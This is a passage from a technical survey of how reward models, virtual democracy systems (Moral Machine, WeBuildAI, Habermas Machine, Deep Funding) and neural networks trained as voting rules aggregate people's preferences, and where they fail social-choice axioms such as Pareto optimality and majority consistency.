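The best fit gives the order X, Y, Z, even though the only judge preferred Z to Y. Y and Z are so close together that no weights of length 1 can separate their scores by more than 0.014, so the order of that pair hardly affects the loss. X is about 70 times as far from each of them as they are from each other, and putting nearly all the weight on the first feature makes both of X's wins much more probable. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limited length to a budget, which is used where it reduces the loss most.

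Without the limit, multiplying this judge's own weights by a large enough number would make all three predictions nearly certain and bring the loss close to zero. When several judges disagree, however, their disagreement is enough to limit the weights. If they split 2 to 1 on a pair, their votes are most probable when the scores are ln 2 apart, and a larger gap makes them less probable.

Suppose two judges score items with weights (1, 1) and a third uses (−1, 0). They compare P at (2, 1), Q at (1, 1), R at (0, 0) and R′, a near-copy of R, at (−0.002, 0.003). The first two judges rank them P, Q, R′, R, and the third ranks them R′, R, Q, P. All three prefer R′ to R, but they disagree about the other five pairs. The weights that best fit their combined comparisons are about (0.35, 0.18), which put R′ slightly below R. Ge and colleagues use a similar arrangement of three items and a near-copy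 of each. Their published proof contains a wrong value, but Nasipuri and colleagues note that the error can be corrected.

The reversal happens only because R′ is so close to R. If R′ were at (−0.02, 0.03), the fit would rank it correctly. A distance of about 0.04 from R, in any direction, is enough to prevent the reversal, whereas P and Q are 1 apart. Such a small error often does little harm, since near-copies usually deserve nearly the same score. But items with similar features can still differ in important ways. For example, two medical answers might have almost identical features even though one gives a dangerous dose.

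### Richer functions

A more flexible function may not solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can still reverse a unanimous preference, even with three judges and two features. Their construction needs more items as the degree rises, from 4 for a weighted sum to 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove the same for neural networks with one hidden layer, if the layer's width and the size of the weights are limited. They conjecture that the result also holds for deeper networks, including the transformers used in language models.

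These results depend on fixing the function first and then choosing items that make it fail. If the items are fixed first, a flexible enough function avoids the problem. With two features, a weighted sum can give any scores to three items that don't lie on a line, so it fits as well as separate scores would. In general, d features are enough for d + 1 items, apart from special arrangements. A reward model with billions of parameters can probably avoid reversals among the items it was trained on. That doesn't guarantee anything about new items, and scoring new items is the reason for fitting a function.

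### Changing the comparisons or the rule

We can also change the data instead of the function. In the one-judge example, we could divide the difference between each pair's features by its length, so that all three differences have length 1. The best weights of length 1 then become about (0.68, 0.73), and Z moves just above Y. But this correction is fragile, because a second vote for X over Y would put Z below Y again. Too many comparisons would then point along the first feature.

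Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a weighted sum satisfies Pareto optimality if at least two judges have different weights and the comparisons all have the same length and point evenly in every direction. The guarantee also covers pairs that nobody compared. Under these conditions, by symmetry, a judge's loss depends only on the length of the fitted weights and the angle between them and the judge's own. If the fitted weights reversed a preference that all the judges shared, turning them could bring them closer in angle to every judge's weights at once. This would lower every judge's loss, so the original weights could not have been the best.

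Another of their counterexamples shows that evenly spread directions are not enough if the lengths differ. Equalising the lengths takes only a small change to the program, but evening out the directions may require reweighting the votes or collecting new ones. It is also unclear how evenly spread the directions must be when there are hundreds of features and a finite number of votes.

Pairwise majority consistency can fail even when the data are perfectly balanced. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. If 51 percent of judges share one set of weights and 49 percent share another, the axiom requires the result to follow the first group on every pair, and to switch to the second group on every pair if that group becomes the majority. A compromise between the two sets of weights may be preferable.

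Another approach is to change the rule by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This restores majority consistency whenever some weights can produce the majority ranking. But Ge and colleagues prove that no rule based only on majorities can guarantee Pareto optimality if its rankings must come from a weighted sum. Even the Kemeny rule loses Pareto optimality when limited to such rankings.

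Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it takes the item with the best Copeland score that some set of weights could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms, and raising the winner on someone's ballot never makes it lose. However, the rule assumes that each judge's ranking follows a weighted sum, and if no weights respect all the unanimous preferences, it returns no ranking.

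If we knew each judge's weights, we could average them. An item that scores higher under every judge's weights also scores higher under the average, so Pareto optimality would hold. For the three judges above, the average is (0.33, 0.67), which correctly puts R′ above R. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses a weighted average of this kind to measure what is good for the group. But someone has to estimate every judge's weights and decide how much each judge counts. Doubling one judge's weights would leave that judge's ranking unchanged but double their influence on the average.

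### Better features can't remove a cycle

Dong and colleagues ask how the features affect the fit when the judges' combined preferences form cycles. Their baseline is the lowest loss any method could reach if it knew the exact probability of every vote. They split a reward model's loss above this baseline into two parts. The first, the embedding loss, comes from features that fail to distinguish different items. The second, the agreement cost, comes from preferences that no set of scores can match, even after items with indistinguishable features are treated as the same.

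In their cycle of three answers, each answer beats the next one in two thirds of votes. If the features distinguish all three, the best scores are equal and every prediction is 50 percent. The extra loss is 0.057 per vote, all of it agreement cost. If the features can't distinguish the first answer from the third, the cycle disappears. The first beats the second two thirds of the time and the third beats it one third of the time, so together they win half the time. The best predictions and the extra loss stay the same, but the loss is now all embedding loss.

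Dong and colleagues call this the representation–rationalizability trade-off. They prove a lower bound on the extra loss, one part of which falls as the features become richer while another can rise. In tests on simulated votes and on people's preferences among jokes and types of sushi, adding features reduced the embedding loss and increased the agreement loss. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

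They conclude that both too few and too many features can be harmful. But if a richer set of features keeps every distinction the poorer set made, any scores that were possible before are still possible. With an exact fit and enough votes, adding features therefore cannot raise the lowest total loss. If an intermediate number of features does best, there must be another cause, such as an imperfect fit or a limit on the scores. Too many features can do harm when votes are scarce, but that is ordinary overfitting and can happen without cycles.

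The split still helps decide what to do about a bad fit. If most of the extra loss is embedding loss, better features should help. If most of it is agreement cost, no scoring function will do much better, and one would have to separate groups of judges or use a method that works directly with pairwise preferences, such as Nash learning.

### How often it happens

Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't estimate how often real reward models reverse unanimous preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often weighted sums do so, using data from the Habermas Machine, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. For each test they combined 500 of these elections (2,000 statements) and described every statement with 768 features from an existing language model.

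They compared Bradley–Terry with two versions of their own method, which lets each item's score differ from the weighted sum by a small correction. The method looks for weights that satisfy every unanimous preference and most majority preferences with the smallest total correction. The second version also penalizes comparisons that the weights alone get wrong. Because the corrections apply only to items in the data, new items have to be scored with the weights alone, and the table shows how the weights performed that way.

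| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majorities reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with a weighted sum | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Smallest correction with the added penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The failure therefore occurs outside contrived examples but is uncommon. The percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs, roughly 750 in each test, were unanimous, and that Bradley–Terry reversed about 17 of them.

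The larger difference, on majorities that were not unanimous, is harder to interpret. Bradley–Terry isn't designed to follow majorities, and a 3 to 2 majority among five people could easily go the other way with another five. Nasipuri and colleagues also counted reversals on the same comparisons they had used for fitting. With 768 weights to adjust, a method designed to satisfy those majorities will do well on them. Testing it on elections left out of the fit would show whether it also scores new statements better.

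This test used fixed features, but developers often adjust a reward model's features during training, so a reward model's rate of reversals could be higher or lower. A developer could measure that rate by setting aside pairs on which several judges all agreed and counting how many the trained model reverses.

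## Predicting the judgements of people who were not asked

A reward model is one scoring function fitted to everyone's votes. *Virtual democracy* instead fits a separate model to each person, predicts how that person would rank a new set of options, and combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule. It suits decisions that come up too often for people to vote each time.

Each person first chooses between pairs of example options, which are described by their features. A program then fits a model to each person's choices. When a new case arises, each model ranks the options, and a voting rule fixed in advance combines the rankings.

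Suppose a donation must go to one of two food pantries. A model of one person's judgements adds 0.5 points for each week since a pantry's last delivery and subtracts 0.2 for each kilometre of driving. A pantry 10 km away that last had a delivery four weeks ago scores 0, and one 3 km away that had a delivery last week scores −0.1. The first pantry ranks higher by 0.1 points, which the logistic curve converts to a 52 percent chance that this person would choose it.

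Learning people's preferences and combining them are separate steps, so each can be checked by itself. Testing the models on some of each person's choices that were held back from training shows how well they predict those choices. Anyone who has the predicted rankings can recount the election or see what another voting rule would have chosen.

### From driverless cars to food donations

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. They had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. The features included the number of victims and their age, gender, health and species. The system was meant only for dilemmas that remain after every technical and legal solution has failed.

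A car can't consult 1.3 million models in a split second, so Noothigattu and colleagues merged them beforehand by averaging their weights. With the merged model, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. They proved that the option with the highest average score wins, or ties for first place, under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for moving up a ballot. If a scores higher than b, every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped, so b can't win under such a rule unless a ties with it. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to other definitions of dominance between options.

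Majority rule and the Borda count agree only because merging the judges has removed their disagreement. In the earlier example, six judges rank the proposals A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A, so majority rule picks A and the Borda count picks B. A merged model gives each proposal a single average score, so both rules must pick the proposal with the highest score. The choice between A and B is then made by the averaging, where it is harder to see.

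Averaging can also give a minority less than its share. Suppose 70 percent of people have one set of weights on two features and 30 percent have another, equally strong and at right angles to the first. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the averaged weights match the minority's preference in 26 percent of the cases where the groups disagree. If the two sets of weights are 150 degrees apart, the groups disagree more often and the figure falls to 12.5 percent.

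The food-donation system WeBuildAI (2019) kept the individual models. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works. A non-profit has to decide which organisation should receive each incoming donation. Its donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made about 100 pairwise choices between possible recipients, based on the type of donation and seven features, such as distance and the date of the last delivery. The models predicted about 90 percent of pairwise choices correctly.

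For each new donation, every person's model ranks hundreds of recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The groups themselves decided how much weight each should have. Whoever handles the donation can click on a recommendation to see its average rank in each group and the features on which it stands out.

### Why the Borda count tolerates prediction errors

A prediction error matters only if it changes the election result. Kahng and colleagues assume that each person's predicted ranking follows a Mallows model centred on their true ranking, so prediction errors often swap neighbouring options but seldom distant ones.

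Suppose 55 percent of people rank three options A, B, C and 45 percent rank them B, C, A. The models put adjacent options in a person's ranking in the right order 80 percent of the time. Under the Mallows model, this means they order options two places apart correctly 91 percent of the time. With many voters, the predictions look like this.

| | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 55% | 48% |
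| Prefer A to C | 55% | 59% |
| Prefer B to C | 100% | 80% |
| Order by majorities | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Borda order | B, A, C | B, A, C |

A's majority over B disappears because the models make more errors about the people who prefer A. Those people rank B directly below A, so the models often swap the two. People who prefer B rank A two places below it, so the models seldom get that pair wrong. With more options in between, even a majority of 62 percent could disappear.

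Kahng and colleagues prove that any rule that satisfies pairwise majority consistency, including Kemeny and Copeland, can rank the options wrongly when it uses predicted votes. However many voters there are, some sets of rankings have clear majorities that the predictions will probably reverse. For the Borda count, they prove that if two options' average scores are far enough apart, the chance of reversing them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. An option's predicted position is rarely far from its true one, so an error in one voter's predicted ranking usually changes the option's score by only a few points.

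They also simulated the Borda count with 100 voters and 40 options. When people's true rankings clustered around one order and the models ordered at least 77 percent of neighbouring pairs correctly, no pair was reversed. Less accurate models reversed some pairs, mostly ones that were nearly tied. The simulation didn't include a majority-based rule, so it doesn't show how much worse such a rule would do in typical cases.

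In the table, the Borda count gives the same order with and without errors, but that order puts B first even though 55 percent of people prefer A. Someone who thinks the majority should decide won't be persuaded by the rule's stability.

The proof also assumes that the models' errors are independent. If nobody recorded whether pantries have refrigerators, every model would overrate the pantries without them, and no voting rule could correct this shared error.

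### Choosing a statement for a group

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (2024) uses predicted rankings to choose a statement for a small group. Each member writes an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common view. A second model predicts from each member's opinion how they would rank the drafts. Schulze's method, a voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, combines these rankings to select the statement shown to the group. The members criticise it, and the system writes a revised version.

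Schulze's method is one of the majority-consistent rules that Kahng and colleagues show to be vulnerable to prediction errors. In a group of five, a single wrong prediction can overturn a 3 to 2 majority. If the models predict each person's preference between two drafts correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, they reverse such a majority about 22 percent of the time.

But a mistake here does less harm than one in a food delivery, because the predictions decide only which draft people see first, and those people then read and criticise it. In the experiments, participants tended to prefer the system's statements to those written by human mediators.

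### Deep Funding: scoring models against a jury

Ethereum, a blockchain network, relies on free software projects written by many separate groups. Deep Funding is an attempt to divide money among these projects without a committee assessing every one. It began in late 2024 with money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Contestants submit models that assign each project a share of the money, jurors compare a small number of pairs, and the models that best match the jurors' answers rank highest.

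This approach differs from virtual democracy because nobody has to model individual jurors. Each contestant proposes the final result directly, so predicting the jurors' judgements and combining them can't be checked as separate steps.

Jurors say which of two projects is more valuable to Ethereum and how many times more valuable it is. The first contest scored each answer by the squared difference between the logarithm of the juror's multiplier and the logarithm of the ratio between the shares the model gave the two projects. If a juror says that A is worth five times as much as B, and a model gives A 4 percent of the money and B 2 percent, the error is (ln 5 − ln 2)² = 0.84.

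Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 judgements on two sets of projects. The first set had 35 core projects, which are fairly similar in importance. Sixty pairs from this set received exactly two votes, and the two jurors chose the same project in 63 percent of them. The second set had 144 components that the core projects depend on. These were much more varied, and jurors agreed on 89 percent of 28 pairs. With so few pairs, each agreement rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points.

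The agreement rate limits how well any model can do. If two random jurors agree 63 percent of the time, a model that doesn't know which juror is voting can predict at most about 76 percent of the choices. For the second set, the limit is about 94 percent.

The second set had 209 votes, so each project appeared in only 2.9 comparisons on average. Even if every vote were a coin toss, we would expect at least 27 percent of projects, or about 39, to have only wins or only losses. Real differences in quality, or an uneven spread of comparisons, would raise that number. The votes would therefore fail Ford's condition, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would give infinite scores. Multipliers avoid this, because a project that wins its only comparison by a factor of three gets a finite lead, but the result then depends heavily on the numbers jurors write down.

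### How the formula moves the money

Suppose two jurors say that A is worth twice as much as B, and a third says 999 times as much. Minimising the squared error in natural logarithms makes A worth 16 times as much as B. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With the switch at an error of 1, it makes A worth 3.3 times as much. Bradley–Terry uses only which project each juror preferred, so three wins out of three give A an infinite lead. If A and B were the only projects, A would get 94, 77 and 100 percent of the money respectively.

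The pilot's organisers used both of the first two formulas. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, reports that they kept squared error for the contest but, to reduce the influence of outlying answers, chose the Huber loss for a parallel prediction market where people bet on the jury's results. The same votes could therefore give the contest and the market different correct answers.

In his notes on Deep Funding, David Gasquez, who competed in both, lists the choice of formula among the main unsolved problems. He writes that the formula has a very large effect on what contestants and projects receive, and that nobody has settled who should choose it or why. Under the Huber loss, one project received 30 percent of the total, a share that jurors thought unreasonable.

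In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez found that removing one juror's 17 answers from the contest's 407 public comparisons changed the projects' weights by an average of 34 percent. Removing any of the other 36 jurors changed them by less than 6 percent. Jurors' choices between projects seem more trustworthy than the multipliers they gave. No juror's choices were circular, but the multipliers often conflicted. For example, a juror might rate A at three times B and B at twice C, but A at only twice C.

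Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' software, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the median multiplier in the trial was 5, while the median ratio in the best overall fit was 1.8. He concludes that jurors exaggerated differences about threefold, but disagreement alone could produce most of that gap. Niemerg found that jurors disagreed about which project was better 40 percent of the time, the rate expected if they split 72 to 28. If every juror in such a split gives a multiplier of 5, the votes partly cancel and the squared-error fit gives a ratio of about 2.

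Dropping the multipliers would solve one problem, but Bradley–Terry could then exaggerate differences in value. If 90 percent of jurors prefer one project to another, the model gives the projects strengths of 9 to 1, even if the first is only slightly more valuable. Noothigattu and colleagues made the same objection to a kidney-exchange scheme that used such strengths to measure the social benefit of treating different patients. The organisers kept the multipliers because they feared that plain choices would spread money too evenly and reward groups for splitting one project into several.

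### Who won the trial

The trial ended in late 2025 with 45 projects, about 700 comparisons and 30 entries. The winning model's predictions determined how the money was divided.

Elaborate models did poorly with so little data. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the contestant duemelin reports fitting one score per project to 374 comparisons, using no other information. Even on those comparisons, the mean squared error was 4.22, which corresponds to missing a juror's multiplier by a factor of nearly 8. Another contestant's neural network reached the provisional top ten but won no points on the final hidden votes. Gasquez calculated that a simple fit to the public votes would have finished in the top three.

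He also had nine language models make 612 comparisons of their own. Weights fitted to these comparisons led the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any of the jurors' votes, and adding those votes didn't improve the score. This suggests that language models can estimate what a panel of experts will think on average, at least about well-known software.

Predicting individuals seems to be harder. Niemerg tried to simulate the ten most active jurors with a language model and found the results "lackluster". The simulated jurors tended to pick whichever project came first and to answer with round numbers such as 5, however large the expected difference was. A hundred simulated voters with the same habits would add little information, because these errors wouldn't average out.

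### What changed in 2026

*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* explains the rules for the next round, which had $350,000 to divide among 98 projects and the software they depend on. The winning model from the trial chose 80 of 201 new candidates for the round. The organisers removed those that were inactive or didn't qualify as infrastructure, leaving 53. These joined 44 projects from the trial and Deep Funding's own project.

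Prices in a prediction market now determine how the money is divided. Traders buy a project's token if they think the jury will value it more highly than the current price implies, and they profit if they are right. A project with a final price of 10 percent would be allocated $35,000. A second market estimates how much of that the project should keep, and a third divides the rest among the components it uses. Gitcoin, the funding platform that hosts the round, says a juror's judgement may override the price if there are signs of manipulation.

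Yeung and colleagues hope that the market will filter out jurors' errors. A token pays out what the jury decides, so its expected payout is the project's true value plus the jury's average bias. If traders can't predict the bias, they can do no better than bet on the true value. But to learn what jurors favour, contestants study the 628 comparisons that the organisers have published from the trial. A trader who knows that the jury overrates famous projects makes money by overrating them too.

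Prices also depend on how much money the organisers put into the market to make trading possible. The organisers acknowledge that prices barely move if this amount is too large and swing wildly if it is too small.

Anyone with an Ethereum name can now be a juror, and a committee of three accepts only judgements with good explanations. Niemerg's software shows jurors a computer-written summary of each project and a suggested answer with a multiplier. Jurors liked the summaries. About 20 people completed the whole process in three months, most of them after a personal request.

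The suggestions create a feedback loop. Niemerg based them on weights that Gasquez had produced, and instructed the language model writing them to depart from those weights less than 10 percent of the time. Jurors see the suggestions before they vote, and their votes settle the market and score the contest, which Gasquez entered again. If jurors trust the suggestions, models that resemble Gasquez's will look more accurate, even if everyone acts in good faith. Hiding the suggestions from a random half of jurors would show how much they influence the votes.

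The contest also showed how easily copying can be mistaken for prediction. On 3 June 2026, the organisers released the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 projects. A contestant called Achankun reports in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that three months of modelling had reduced the error from 0.43 to 0.26. Copying the published weights and giving the other 48 projects almost nothing reduced it to nearly zero and took first place on the public leaderboard. This entry should score worse on the votes still held back for the final ranking, but the public score no longer measured whether a model could value a project the jury hadn't assessed.

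A good score on hidden votes shows only that a model agrees with the jury. In the same thread, another contestant ranked projects by how much other software depends on them and found a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with the jury's weights. Jurors gave most credit to specifications and to the programs that run the network, which other software rarely lists as dependencies. The jury may well be right, but the contest has no independent measure of value to check the jury's weights against.

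### People whom the models predict badly

Models can be 90 percent accurate on average and still do little better than guessing for one group. This is especially likely for minorities if a model fills gaps in a person's answers with what most people think.

Suppose 80 people from a large community prefer B to A by 42 to 38, and all 20 members of a minority prefer A, so A would win by 58 to 42 if everyone voted. If the models predict each person's preference correctly 95 percent of the time for the large community but only half the time for the minority, then on average they predict 86 percent of preferences correctly but have B winning by 52 to 48. They get the winner wrong because their predictions are no better than chance for the minority, whose votes would have decided the election.

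Accuracy should therefore be reported separately for each group. If the models are equally likely to be wrong about someone who prefers A and someone who prefers B, the predicted totals can be corrected. For example, if the models are right 70 percent of the time for a group of 20 and predict that 14 of them prefer A, the best estimate is that all 20 do. At 50 percent accuracy, the totals can't be corrected, and the only remedy is to ask those people more questions or let them vote directly.

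People may also answer strategically once they know that a model will vote on their behalf. *Classes of Aggregation Rules* warns that such a system should not give anyone an advantage for lying about their preferences or taking part several times. Otherwise, one dishonest set of answers could affect every later decision.

### Consent and changes of mind

The Moral Machine site was built to study how people make moral decisions, and Noothigattu and colleagues realised afterwards that visitors' answers could also be used to automate decisions. People who answer a questionnaire haven't necessarily agreed to be represented in every future case, and they might answer more carefully if they knew that a car would act on the result. The case for consent is much stronger in the food-donation system, because its voters knew what their answers were for and helped decide how much each group should count.

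A model also keeps predicting a person's old judgements after they have changed their mind or learned something new. Gasquez lists drifting preferences among Deep Funding's open problems. One developer who reviewed the weights that Niemerg's software suggested argued that a component deserved much more weight because upcoming work would need it. The software had no information about that work.

The simplest safeguard is to keep asking people about a random sample of real cases, without showing them the prediction first. If the models' accuracy has fallen from 90 to 80 percent, a sample of 100 new answers will detect the drop nearly nine times out of ten. People should also be able to see how their model voted, correct it and withdraw it.

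## Training a neural network as the aggregation rule

In virtual democracy, trained models predict the votes and a fixed rule such as the Borda count combines them. A neural network can replace the fixed rule, taking the votes as input and returning the winner. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of weights, which are numbers that a training program adjusts, rather than on a formula someone wrote.

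### From votes to winners

Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, built networks for elections in which every voter ranks every item. A network needs numbers as input, so each place on a ballot becomes a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the item in that place. With three items, A is 1, 0, 0 and B is 0, 1, 0, so the ranking B, A, C becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. An election with 77 voters and 7 items takes 77 × 7 × 7 = 3,773 numbers, and the spare places are zeros for smaller elections. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each item, and every item above 0.5 wins, so there can be several winners or none.

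One way to train the network is to have it copy a known rule. A program generates random elections, works out the winners under that rule, and adjusts the network's weights to move the outputs towards 1 for winners and 0 for the rest.

The other way needs no existing rule. The program minimises a loss that measures how badly the outputs break an axiom. For Pareto optimality, the loss is

L = Σ (output for b),

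where the sum runs over every pair a, b in which all voters prefer a to b. Take the earlier election in which two voters rank R, G, B and five rank B, R, G. The only unanimous preference is for R over G. If the outputs are 0.6 for B, 0.4 for R and 0.2 for G, the loss is 0.2. G already loses, but training still pushes its output down. A simple count of broken axioms would be useless for training, because most small changes to the weights would leave it the same.

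On its own, this loss would teach the network to elect nobody. Hornischer and Terzopoulou therefore add a loss equal to 0.5 minus the highest output, or zero if the highest output is above 0.5. If all three outputs fell to 0.1, the Pareto loss would drop to 0.1 but the added loss would be 0.4, so the total loss would rise. They build losses for other axioms in a similar way. The anonymity loss, for example, measures how much the outputs change when the program shuffles the voters.

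### Copying a rule without its principles

Hornischer and Terzopoulou compared three network designs. A multi-layer perceptron connects every input to every unit in the next layer. A convolutional network, which comes from image recognition, treats the ballots as a picture and detects local patterns. A word-embedding classifier treats each ranking as a word, turns it into a list of numbers and averages the lists, so the order of the voters can't affect the result.

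Each design learned to copy Plurality (the item with the most first places wins), Borda and Copeland, in elections with up to 77 voters and 7 items. The votes came from four distributions. Impartial culture makes every ranking equally likely. The Mallows model clusters rankings around a common order. The urn model makes each ranking more likely to be drawn again after a voter draws it. The Euclidean model places voters and items at random points on a plane, and voters prefer closer items.

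On impartial-culture votes, the word-embedding network trained to copy Plurality gave the correct result in 95.4 percent of elections but was neutral in only 80.5 percent. In the rest, relabelling the items changed which one won. Few organisers could defend a result that depends on the order in which the proposals were entered. The networks fell short of neutrality under every rule, design and distribution, and the two designs that read voters in order also broke anonymity.

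But the neutrality test is stricter than the accuracy test. It applies 50 random relabellings to each election, and a single inconsistent answer counts as a failure. If the network made independent errors 4.6 percent of the time, an election with seven items would fail about nine times in ten. The actual failure rate, about one in five across elections of all sizes, suggests that the errors are concentrated in a minority of elections, probably close ones.

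Adding copies of the training elections, with the items relabelled and the winners relabelled to match, generally made networks no more neutral than adding the same number of new elections, and it made some less neutral. Shuffling the voters didn't reliably improve anonymity either. The copies did reduce the need for new elections, since two of the three designs were almost as accurate when 90 percent of their examples were relabelled copies.

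*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of learned voting rules and auctions, suggests some reasons for the gap. Training checks the network's answer to one election at a time, while an axiom such as neutrality concerns how its answers to different elections relate. Near a tie, a tiny change can also flip the winner.

### Training on axioms alone

Hornischer and Terzopoulou then trained networks on the axiom losses alone, with up to 55 voters and 5 items. The best was a word-embedding network trained to elect Condorcet winners, respect unanimous preferences and always name a winner. To make it neutral, the program runs it on every relabelling of the items, converts each output back to the original labels and averages the results.

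They scored this network and 16 known rules on five axioms, using 400 random elections in which each axiom applied. The table gives some of the results for impartial-culture votes, in percent.

| Rule | Elects the Condorcet winner | Independence | Average of all five axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 80.2 | 28.5 | 81.8 |
| Copeland | 100 | 28.0 | 85.6 |
| Borda | 95.5 | 37.2 | 86.5 |
| Best network | 96.8 | 41.2 | 87.6 |
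| Kemeny | 100 | 39.2 | 87.9 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 43.0 | 88.6 |

Stable Voting is a recent rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the sizes of the majorities to choose.

Every rule in the table scores 100 on the other three axioms (anonymity, neutrality and Pareto optimality), so its average is 60 points plus a fifth of each score shown. Weighting the axioms equally lets a rule make up for rejecting Condorcet winners by doing better on independence. The network rejects about 3 percent of Condorcet winners, and someone who believes in majority rule wouldn't accept that in exchange for a better independence score.

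The independence score comes from a test that creates 256 altered elections for each pair of winner and loser, with every voter keeping the same order for those two items. The rule fails if the loser wins in any of them, so a test with more alterations would give lower scores. About a quarter of the tested elections have only two items, and every rule passes those because there is nothing to alter, which adds about 25 points to each score. In elections with three or more items, all of these rules fail most of the time.

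With 400 elections, a score near 40 has a standard error of about 2.5 points. When Hornischer and Terzopoulou repeated the test five times, the network averaged 88.5 and Stable Voting 88.1. The network also led on Euclidean votes but trailed on Mallows and urn votes. It is therefore about as good as the best known rules by this measure, but not clearly better.

Longer training raised the Condorcet score from 97.5 to 100, but the independence score fell from 46 to 35, and then to 32 with an added loss meant to improve it. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect score on all five axioms, and these two seem to conflict here.

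The network's winners differed from those of every known rule in at least 9 percent of elections, which Hornischer and Terzopoulou take as evidence that it found a new rule. This difference is modest, since Borda and Copeland disagree in 14 percent of elections, and much of it consists of adding or dropping tied winners. The closest match was Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. The published percentages imply that the network and Black's rule each named a winner that the other left out in only about 2 percent of elections.

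### Guarantees that don't depend on training

A network that sees only the win table is anonymous whatever its weights are, because the table doesn't record who cast which vote. *DeepVoting* (Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) gave networks summaries of this kind instead of full ballots. These networks needed about 100,000 weights, while earlier ones had millions. Given a table showing only which item won each pair, they copied the Copeland rule perfectly, while the best earlier network had managed 83 percent.

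The choice of summary also limits what a network can learn. No network can reproduce Plurality from a win table, because the table doesn't show first choices. A network can fail even when the summary contains enough information. The number of voters who put each item in each position determines the Borda winner, but the network given those numbers found the winner only 8.6 percent of the time, about as often as guessing among the 11 items would.

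Averaging over relabellings guarantees neutrality but takes 120 runs of the network for five items, 5,040 for seven and 3.6 million for ten. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (Li, Shah and Giusti, 2026) avoids these repeated runs by representing the election as a graph, with a point for each voter and each item and a link carrying each voter's score for each item. The network performs the same calculation at every item, so swapping two items swaps their outputs. The same property makes it anonymous and lets it accept any number of items. After training on elections with at most 10 items, it copied Borda perfectly on elections with 20.

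A filter on the outputs can guarantee more. Li and colleagues suggest allowing only items in the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every item outside it, to win. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member, so even a badly trained network has to elect it. On the cyclic table, the Smith set contains all three items, so the filter would still allow C to win even though it lost to A by 15 to 0. Guaranteeing Pareto optimality would therefore need a separate filter.

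Filters don't work for axioms that compare one election with another, such as *participation*, which requires that nobody get a better result by not voting. Matone and colleagues retrained their networks with a penalty for breaking this axiom. On 1,056 test elections, the Copeland network's penalty fell from 0.22 to zero (to four decimal places), and the network copied Copeland almost as well as before.

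That test shows that failures are rare but can't rule them out. With at least 4 items and 12 voters, no rule that names a single winner can both satisfy participation and always elect the Condorcet winner. The paradox arises in only about 4 percent of elections, so a small test can easily miss the cases that remain.

A low penalty can also be meaningless, because voters never gain by staying at home if the rule ignores their votes. Matone and colleagues' network for instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the item with the fewest first choices, had a penalty of zero before any retraining. But it picked the right winner only 10.6 percent of the time, and its errors were about what one would expect if it gave every item the same chance.

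Certification, a proof that a trained network obeys an axiom on every possible input, would settle the matter. An and Du list this as an open problem for voting. Researchers have certified some auction networks in restricted settings. To check whether bidders in an auction can gain by lying, a program searches for the most profitable lie. An and Du report that weak searches miss some of these lies, so an auction can look truthful in training but fail under a stronger search.

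### When most pairs have no votes

Hornischer and Terzopoulou, Matone and colleagues, and Anil and Bao (whose work on welfare is discussed next) all trained networks on complete rankings. Using sparse pairwise votes instead would change the input, the axioms and the training data.

A table of vote shares treats one win out of one the same as 100 out of 100, so the network would also need the number of votes on each pair, including pairs with no votes. Fifteen complete rankings can't produce the cyclic table, so a network trained on complete rankings would have had no similar examples to learn from. Some axioms would need new definitions, because missing pairs can make it impossible to tell whether there is a Condorcet winner, and a single vote on a pair would count as a unanimous preference.

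The simulated elections would also have to imitate how organisers choose pairs and how judges make mistakes. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) proposes this kind of training for votes that are noisy readings of a true quality. The simulation can use any model of errors, and the trained rule gives a probability for each outcome, in effect approximating a posterior. Its accuracy is limited by how well the simulation matches real votes. A Bradley–Terry model with a prior already handles missing pairs without training. A network is worth training only if the errors follow a pattern that Bradley–Terry can't represent, such as a bias that many judges share.

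### Learning to maximise welfare

Learned rules have a clearer purpose when the goal is a quantity that can be calculated in simulations. In *Learning to Elect*, Anil and Bao (2021) simulated voters with known utilities and trained networks to identify the candidate with the highest total utility from the voters' rankings alone. When all divisions of utility among the candidates were equally likely, the best network identified that candidate 69 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for Borda and 42 percent for Plurality.

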